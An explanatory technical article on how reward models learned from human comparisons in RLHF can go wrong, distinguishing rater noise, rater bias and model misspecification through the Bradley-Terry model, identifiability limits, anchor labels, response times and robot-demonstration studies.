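# Telling rater noise, rater bias and model misspecification apart in learned reward models

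## How a reward model is learned, and three ways it can go wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers train it on comparisons in which people look at two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers then use its scores to train the AI system. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

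A reward model's scores sometimes seem to conflict with anything a person could want. For example, an answer with a mistake may outscore a correct one, apparently because it is longer. The people who made the training comparisons may have been careless, they may share a bias, or the model may have learned the wrong thing from good comparisons. These faults need different fixes, but they can look much alike in the data.

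### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts with good human-written answers. Next they collect human comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. Developers use comparisons because qualities such as tone or safety have no single correct answer to copy, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

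A person who makes these choices is called a rater. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives a typical example. A rater compares two answers to a prompt asking why the sky is blue, and picks the one that explains the scattering of short wavelengths over a vague one that says it is basically just physics. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

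To get from choices to scores, someone has to assume how raters choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With one extra coefficient it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow reward differences. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the higher-reward output approaches 100%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that leaving β out, as the plain Bradley-Terry model does, amounts to setting it to 1.

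In the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", only differences in reward affect the predicted choices, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. β and the size of the rewards enter only as a product, so β is hard to estimate from choices alone. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one.

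In the last stage, the reward model provides the reward, which in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the environment. Training aims to maximise the policy's average score minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for drifting from the starting model. Under this objective, the best policy's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the output's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the score is in the exponent, a small error in it can cause a large change in behaviour when the penalty is light.

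OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal meant to flag good answers had accidentally given higher scores to creature metaphors during training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread these metaphors to other modes.

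### Noise and bias in the raters

Suppose a company finds that its reward model favours long answers. The numbers in this example are invented. A correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one. Three kinds of rater compare a correct answer with a longer, wrong one, and the company fits a reward model to their choices with β set to 1.

| Rater | Chance of picking the correct answer | Chance that a majority of 5 labels is correct | Expected correct picks in 1,000 labels | Reward gap learned |
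| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | σ(1) = 73% | 88% | 731 | +1 |
| β = 0.5 | σ(0.5) = 62% | 72% | 622 | +0.5 |
| β = 1, adds 1.5 for length | σ(1 − 1.5) = 38% | 28% | 378 | −0.5 |

The second row shows rater noise, meaning errors without a consistent direction, which average out over many labels. Each label from this rater has a 38% chance of being wrong, but out of 1,000 labels around 622 will be correct, give or take about 15, so the majority is almost certain to be right. The third row shows rater bias, meaning errors in a consistent direction, which remain however many labels the company collects. Here the majority is wrong, and collecting more labels makes a wrong majority more likely.

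Noise still halves the learned gap in the second row, although the correct answer scores higher. If τ is 0.25 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the policy trained on the first rater's choices prefers the correct answer by about 55 to 1, and the policy trained on the noisy rater's choices prefers it by about 7 to 1. The policy trained on the biased rater's choices prefers the long wrong answer by about 7 to 1, although that rater picked it by less than 2 to 1.

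Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, produced this kind of collapse on purpose. They took test questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, paired the sound answer to each with the answer the bias favours, and controlled how often the biased answer won. When the two won equally often, a policy trained with β = 1 gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time. When the biased answer won three times out of four, the figure fell to 1.8%, against 42.4% for the same language model before this training. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help. This is expected, because a single β for the whole dataset changes how reliable all the labels are assumed to be, but not which answer most of them favour. The labels were synthetic, with one set wrong answer per question, so the collapse is probably cleaner than one real raters would cause.

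A bias may affect only some raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), if a share f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of preferring an output has shifted by δ, the average chance shifts by fδ, whether or not the raters err independently. In the running example, the length habit lowers the chance of a correct pick by 35 points, from 73% to 38%. When only some raters have the habit, the majority of labels becomes wrong once about 65% come from the biased group. Below that share, the bias only shrinks the learned gap, much as noise does.

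Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that the strain of annotation work gives raters shared habits, but they present no measurements from actual preference data. Their arithmetic holds for any shared habit, though, and it also applies to noise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within a group are correlated at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so noise averages out far more slowly than the label count suggests.

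Other biases have more direct evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues report work in which raters of language-model outputs favoured assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. They also describe a control task in which the system learned behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle.

Raters often disagree, but their rate of agreement is a poor guide to which fault is present. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects. In the running example, two noisy raters agree on a pair 53% of the time, and so do two length-biased raters.

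### Faults in the reward model

Even if the raters are not at fault, a reward model can be misspecified, meaning that a fault in the model or its assumptions stops it from recovering what the raters' choices express. A model that accurately reproduces its raters' length bias is not misspecified in this sense, because the problem lies in the choices themselves. Misspecification takes three forms.

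A reward model can be misspecified because it lacks a feature. Casper and colleagues note that human feedback can depend on context missing from the reward model's training examples. A feature can also be missing because the reward model cannot compute it. Suppose the company's raters have β = 1 and care only about correctness, but the reward model is too weak to check the answers. If correct answers in the data tend to be longer, length is the best predictor available to the reward model, so it will score answers by length.

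A reward model can also go wrong because it makes a wrong assumption about how raters choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair has a score gap of 1. The gaps add up to 2, so raters must pick A over C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the known violations of the model. In a cycle, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. Suppose each of those preferences holds 73% of the time and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then all equal and predict 50% for every pair, as if these fairly consistent raters had chosen at random.

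Pooling raters with different tastes also breaks the assumption. If one rater wants short answers and another wants detailed ones, both may be choosing without error, but no single reward function fits both. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the learned reward follows the majority's preferences.

Researchers only partly understand how much harm a wrong assumption does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human choice can produce large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Their study concerns learning from demonstrations, and the large errors are a worst case, so it does not imply that ordinary reward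 models are very inaccurate. Building in a specific theory of human error is also risky. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, warn that the wrong theory can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

The remaining form is wrong generalisation from too few kinds of comparison. Suppose that in every pair the company collected, the correct answer was also the longer one. "Prefer correct answers" and "prefer long answers" then fit the labels equally well, and more pairs of the same kind will never separate them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* makes the general point that a low training loss guarantees a good match to the true reward only where the training data are dense. Policy training can push outputs well outside that region. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives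 a hypothetical example in which raters like a few emojis, the reward model learns that emojis are good, and the policy ends up putting them in everything.

Some authors use "misspecification" only for the first two forms. Casper and colleagues discuss the representation of human values under "problem misspecification" and treat wrong generalisation as a separate problem that can occur even with correct labels. Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, likewise separates "reward misgeneralization" from "model misspecification", with ambiguous preferences as a further category. The narrower usage is practical because data with wider coverage can correct wrong generalisation but cannot supply a feature that the reward model is unable to compute.

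All of this makes a learned preference for length hard to trace. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, a feature that the preference data reward but that has no fixed relationship to what people find acceptable once the system is in use. For the company, the spurious part is length. The same split describes both a reward model that learned to favor length from its raters and one that learned to do so from lopsided pairs.

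### A coefficient too low to believe

In practice, the question tends to come up when an analyst fits β against a reference objective, an independent standard of what is better, such as verified correctness. The analyst looks for the β that best explains the raters' choices, or the choices implied by the reward model's scores. The fitted β is so low that, read literally, it means the raters hardly cared which answer was correct.

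The length-biased rater picks the correct answer 38% of the time when the wrong answer is longer, and σ(1 + 1.5), or 92%, of the time when the correct answer is longer. Over an even mix of the two cases, the rater is right 65% of the time. An analyst who scores the choices on correctness alone will fit a β of about 0.62, although the rater's actual β is 1. That fit makes the rater nearly indistinguishable from the merely noisy rater, whose β is 0.5.

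Collecting more labels helps with noise but not with bias. When the problem is noise, even doubtful labels tend to be worth having. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a summarization project in which discarding low-confidence comparisons generally did not improve the reward model. Buying more labels from a biased rater wastes money, and a typical multi-batch contract for human data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course. Bias needs either a different way of collecting labels, such as showing raters answers of matched length or giving them tools to check facts, or a correction to the labels or scores afterwards.

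Fixing misspecification requires a different model or broader data. Dragan recommends keeping a full distribution over possible reward functions instead of a single best guess, and says that this handles spurious correlations but does not help when the feedback is systematically biased. Subtracting the value of length is also a mistake if the raters wanted the detail that long answers contain, because it removes something they were right to reward.

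## What comparisons alone cannot settle

The noisy rater in the running example has β = 0.5 and thinks a correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one. Another rater might have β = 1 and think a correct answer is worth only 0.5 more. Both pick the correct answer σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. With a million labels, we could estimate the 62% very precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of the two raters had produced them.

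Several limits of this kind remain no matter how many comparisons a company collects. The company needs information besides the comparisons to get past them, and each limit requires different information.

### Noise or weak preference

The company needs to know which kind of rater it has to decide how strongly to train the policy towards correct answers. A learned gap of 0.5 is right if the raters think correctness matters only a little, but it is half the true gap if they were careless. To tell these cases apart, the company needs some pairs whose reward gap it already knows. Kaufmann and colleagues note that nobody can identify β without such a calibration reward, which is unavailable for most tasks.

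If every comparison has the same β, the damage is modest. The learned scores are in the right order, and the company can correct for the wrong scale by adjusting the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the damage is worse when β varies from pair to pair. Xing treats β as a measure of how much of the relevant difference the rater notices. An even split can then mean that a pair is "hard because close", with two outputs of nearly equal value, or "hard because hidden", with a large difference that raters miss, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the two outputs similar scores in both cases.

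Differences that raters find hard to notice can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but A's merits are hard to notice, while B is obviously better than C. At one scale of the example, raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet if the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best-fitting scores rank B above A, at about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B's easy wins over C raise its score by more than its narrow losses to A lower it.

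A low β also makes labels less informative. Xing derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two outputs is better. With a reward gap of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 4 labels at β = 1, 14 at β = 0.5 and 325 at β = 0.1, and no number is enough at β = 0.

Uneven attention does show up in the comparison data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log odds of choosing the first over the second, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. The log odds must therefore add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. In the example they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

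Xing ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. In simulations where a single score per model was correct, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and less than 3.5% in 95% of runs. The excess is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing points out that pooling different prompts and raters could cause it. The test can therefore detect that the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, but it gives little indication of why.

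The test cannot detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater adds 1.5 to the reward of a long output, the bonus depends only on the output, so it cancels around a loop just as the reward does. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, with the bonus included in the reward.

### What two anchors add

A more flexible reward model might seem able to separate noise from weak preference by estimating the noise itself. A Gaussian reward model does this by giving each output a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people's judgments of it vary. The chance of preferring A to B is then

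Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and plays the part of σ.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone do not determine r and s. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model. So does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% chance that people prefer the output with the higher mean, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

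Their remedy is to add judgments of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, saying whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If a response exceeds them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 2, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher one has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so s = 1 and r = 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, r is still 1 but s is 2, so people disagree more about a response of the same average quality. One threshold would not be enough, because an 84% chance of exceeding 0 fits both r = 1 with s = 1 and r = 2 with s = 2.

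The thresholds supply a unit of measurement. The values 0 and 2 are a convention, but once the company adopts them, a gap of 1 means the same thing for every pair. Fang and colleagues tested the anchored model on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge. It modelled preferences better than the alternatives they tried, and policies trained with it also performed better.

The result depends on the anchor labels measuring the same quality as the comparisons. Fang and colleagues took these labels from other reward models and language models acting as judges, because existing preference datasets often lack ratings of single responses. If those models also favor long answers, long answers will pass the thresholds too often, and their estimated means will be too high. Anchors can separate noise from weak preference, but they cannot show whether a preference for length is a mistake.

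### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can separate what a person wants from the person's biases. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data would not help.

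Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that behaviour. Caution does not help much, because whatever an AI system does on a person's behalf, some reward function compatible with that person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks like a cheat, and the obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then show that three absurd explanations are very simple:

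- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets the negative of that reward, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these three explanations needs only a few more lines than a program for the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour program, because running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

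Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour might be that they want R and are mostly rational in pursuing it. If the reward function is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is about as short, but in it the person wants the opposite of R and almost always acts against that goal.

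Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. An acceptable explanation has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

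This part of the argument is the weakest. Human behaviour is very complex, and the acceptable explanation might be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Showing that an explanation is complicated does not show that another is simpler. A similar argument could be made against using simplicity to divide the history of the universe into physical laws and initial conditions, yet simplicity seems a good guide there.

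The reversal of wants does not depend on the conjecture. A strict search for the shortest program would still choose one of the two explanations, but the programs might differ in length by only a few symbols, and that difference would depend on the programming language. Program length is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a person loves or hates what they pursue.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think from his confident play that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both motives, even though they are opposites here.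 Most people could tell which motive she has by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, because they already share many assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

### How much of this applies to raters

A comparison is a situation with two possible actions, so the argument covers raters too. In the Bradley-Terry model, β(r(A) − r(B)) stays the same when β and both rewards change sign, so a rater who wants correct answers and usually picks them makes the same choices as one who wants wrong answers and usually fails to pick them. Requiring β to be at least zero excludes the second rater. Few people would object to this requirement, but it is a normative assumption that no set of choices could confirm.

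Even then, many explanations fit the data. Xing models the log odds of each choice as β times the reward gap plus a default, which is a push towards one output that does not come from its reward. For any rewards and any non-negative values of β, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Fewer reward functions fit if defaults are ruled out, but if β can differ between pairs, every reward function that ranks each pair as the majority did still fits.

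Here are five explanations of the length-biased rater's choices. The numbers are invented, as before.

| Explanation | Value of correctness | Value of length | β | Mistaken push towards the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length is a bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Length is a value | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Some of each | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker values, steadier choices | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
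| Reversed wants | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

All five predict exactly the same choices, but they call for different actions. The company should remove the effect of length from the scores only to the extent that it is a mistake.

Unlike the people in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, raters are asked directly which output is better. Treating their answers as at least loosely connected to that question is a mild normative assumption. Kaufmann and colleagues count this directness as an advantage of feedback over demonstrations, and add that a system can choose its queries to separate preferences from irrelevant noise. Well-chosen queries can reduce the number of labels needed, but Xing's limits on recovering the reward also hold when each query depends on earlier answers, so choosing queries well does not reveal a difference that raters fail to notice.

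Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, and modest assumptions do remove the impossibility. Shah and colleagues, working with simulated people moving around a grid, assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since a person with reversed wants can be consistent too. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer can learn from those tasks how the person plans, then infer what they want in the others.

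Learning the person's biases sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But it required a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's errors made the rewards worse by far more than learning the biases improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about rationality did better. Estimation therefore remains hard even when the theorem is not an obstacle.

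An assumption about errors can itself add information about preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall disappears over time, it can generally learn only which action the agent prefers in each state. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the general form of the Bradley-Terry assumption, also lets the observer learn how strong those preferences are. Under this assumption, worse mistakes are rarer, so the observer can infer from how often the agent makes a mistake how much worse the agent considers that action than its preferred one.

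Some assumptions are also safer than others. Kaufmann and colleagues cite theoretical work on demonstrations that found inference based on Boltzmann rationality tolerates a fairly wide range of errors in the model of the person, while inference that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none.

### How wrong the model of the rater can be

Any assumption about how people make mistakes will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* examines how much error this can cause in the reward a system learns from demonstrations. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and error in the assumed model of the person by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more.

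Their worst case applies to any setting with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model of the person and any set of observed actions. They construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible value.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. In the paper's example, a person choosing a number between 0 and 1 prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1, and the only observed choice is 1. A learner who does not know about this quirk will conclude that the person likes high numbers. The learner's model is still almost exactly right about the person's behaviour as a whole, because the range is so narrow that the person seldom chooses from it.

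A comparison has only two possible actions, so this construction does not carry over to raters, but a milder problem does. If raters choose one output 99.9% of the time, the implied score gap at β = 1 is 6.9, and if they choose it 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore changes the gap by a third. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, mentions the same sensitivity for probabilities near 0 or 1.

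The reassuring result is that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Because the bound is on squared error, halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

The bound holds under two conditions:

- One set of reward parameters is the unique best explanation of the data under the correct model of the person.
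- The real behaviour and the assumed model are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount c.

Roughly, strong log-concavity requires that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

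For a single Bradley-Terry comparison with β = 1, the log-likelihood curve bends downward everywhere, but less as the reward gap grows. Its curvature falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to about 0.007 at a gap of 5, so a bound that has to cover gaps as large as 5 is almost 40 times looser than one for outputs with nearly equal rewards.

The uniqueness condition matters more for the company's problem, because it excludes all the ambiguity in the table above. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan say they treat identifiability as a separate question. Their bound shows that a slightly wrong model of human error leads to a slightly wrong reward, provided that a correct model would identify a single reward.

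Their experiments fit the bound. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In each case, small errors in the assumed model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the way they played.

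In all these tests the learner had to infer a single number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. It therefore had little opportunity to confuse a bias with a value, which is what makes the length example difficult. The experiments are good evidence that the worst case is unusual, but much weaker evidence that inference from comparisons of long texts is equally stable.

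### What can break the tie

Response times are one source of outside information, and companies can record them cheaply. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the problem that, if the distribution of the noise is unknown, even a clear majority of a person's choices does not reveal which option they prefer. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, although y is better by 0.5 on average.

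People generally choose faster when the difference seems larger. In this example the choices of y would be the fast ones, so an analyst who saw the response times would have reason not to trust the majority. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the majority can be trusted, whatever the shape of the noise, if choices of y are not much faster than choices of x. More precisely, if a person chooses x with probability p > 1/2, the share of the y choices made by any time t must be at most p/(1 − p) times the share of the x choices made by then.

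Xing measured how much information response times add, using an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. The fitted β also varied between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a rater may be slow because a text is long, so the gain for reward models could be smaller. *ResponseRank* does use response times as a sign of how strong a preference is. However, response times cannot identify a bias, since a quick choice of the longer answer could come from a strong preference or a strong habit.

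Items with known answers provide information that comparisons alone do not. The company could show raters pairs of equal length for which it has verified the correct answer, and define the difference in value as 1. A rater who picks the correct answer 73% of the time has β = 1 on that scale. The company could then use pairs of unequal length to measure the bias of 1.5 towards the longer answer. This is the same strategy as using tasks with known rewards to learn how people plan, and it works only if raters treat the test items like the rest of their work.

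Items with known answers can measure how much length sways raters' choices, but calling that effect a mistake requires a further judgment that length should not count. Anchors require the same judgment, because someone must decide what the thresholds measure. The company could ask the raters whether they endorse their preference for length, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such answers are unstable. They cite studies in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

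The company therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake and state its definition openly. It might treat extra length as valuable only when it adds correct and relevant detail. Raters' choices between a short answer and a padded version of it would then measure their length bias, while choices between the short answer and a more detailed one would measure that bias combined with the value of the added detail.

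## What a low fitted rationality shows

Suppose the company chooses correctness as its reference objective, fits β to its raters' choices and gets a value close to zero. The obvious explanation is that the raters were careless. Robotics researchers, who got the same result when teaching robots by demonstration, suggest that the person may instead be choosing carefully by a standard that the learner cannot represent.

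*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) is based on the observation that if a person's input looks unlikely under every reward the learner can represent, the learner's set of rewards is probably wrong. Tracking uncertainty over the candidate rewards does not reveal this by itself, because their probabilities must add up to one. The least bad candidate can still get a high probability when the evidence counts against all of them.

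### Inferring β together with the reward

In their experiments, a robot arm learns from people how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. Three features describe a path x: how efficient the motion is, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. Bobu and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The chance that a person demonstrates path x is

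P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

Here Φ(x) lists the path's three feature values, θ lists their weights, θ·Φ(x) is the total cost, and the sum runs over all paths x′ the person could have shown. With only two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The usual practice is to fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown, and after each demonstration the robot updates its beliefs about θ and β together:

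b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄)

The probability of a combination of weights and β is b(θ, β) before the demonstration and b′(θ, β) after it. The sum covers every combination (θ̄, β̄), so the new probabilities add up to one. In practice, the researchers used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and a sample of 1,500 paths instead of every possible path.

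In this role, β measures how well the robot can explain what the person did. Bobu and colleagues call it situational confidence. The idea comes from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), where a robot predicts how people will move and uses β to estimate how reliable its predictions are.

Because β and the size of the weights appear in the model only as a product, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1. Even then, β has no universal scale, so a value is low only relative to the values that well-explained inputs produce. They therefore suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to choose a cutoff.

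A low β also limits the damage from a misunderstanding. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the same behaviour, so the demonstration leaves the robot's beliefs about the weights unchanged. If β were fixed at a high value, the robot's beliefs would shift towards whichever weights fit the demonstration least badly.

### Three demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with three demonstrations. The first is a path that an optimiser computed to keep the cup as close to the table as possible. The robot puts most of its probability on the right weights and on the highest available β. In the second, a person tries to do the same thing by hand. The robot again finds the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty.

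The third demonstration is also a computed path, optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body is not one of the robot's three features. The robot spreads its probability almost evenly over all the weights and concentrates it on the lowest values of β. The demonstration contains no noise, so anyone who read β as a measure of skill would mistake a perfect demonstrator for a nearly random one.

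The researchers then collected demonstrations from 12 people. When the task was to keep away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β on the right weights. Fitting all 12 together still gave the right weights, but because two people had come too close to the laptop, the most probable β fell to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When the task was to keep the cup away from the body, β was low both for a single demonstration and for all 12.

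Two other tasks went less well. In one, the person was in a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path lowers the cup to table height at once, but most people lowered it gradually. One such demonstration did not clearly identify the weights, though all 12 together did. Confidence can therefore be high when the feature that matters is missing and low when it is present.

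### Corrections by hand

People can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot has to respond quickly, which rules out the full joint update, so Bobu and colleagues derive a shortcut that estimates β from the push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The symbols have these meanings:

- u is the push, as a list of the turning forces the person applied to the robot's joints, and ‖u‖² is its squared size, a measure of effort.
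- u* is the smallest push that would have changed the path's features in the same way.
- k is the number of entries in u, which is seven for an arm with seven joints.
- λ is the weight the model gives to the person's effort as a cost.
- β̂ is the estimate of β.

The formula assumes that people first decide how to change the features and then choose a push, with wasteful pushes exponentially less likely. The log-likelihood of β is then (k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) plus a constant, and β̂ is the value that maximizes it. For example, suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10. If the smallest sufficient push, u*, has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5, but if its squared size is 3, β̂ is only 0.5. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down and waste little effort, but a person trying to set the cup upright may lower it by accident, with a push that is a very inefficient way of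 lowering it.

To determine how low a β̂ is too low, the researchers had 12 more people each correct a feature the researchers had chosen, and computed β̂ with and without that feature in the robot's set. β̂ was significantly higher when the set included the feature (p = 0.0017). The robot uses the two distributions to estimate, from each new β̂, the probability that its features can explain the correction, and it learns less from the correction when that probability is low.

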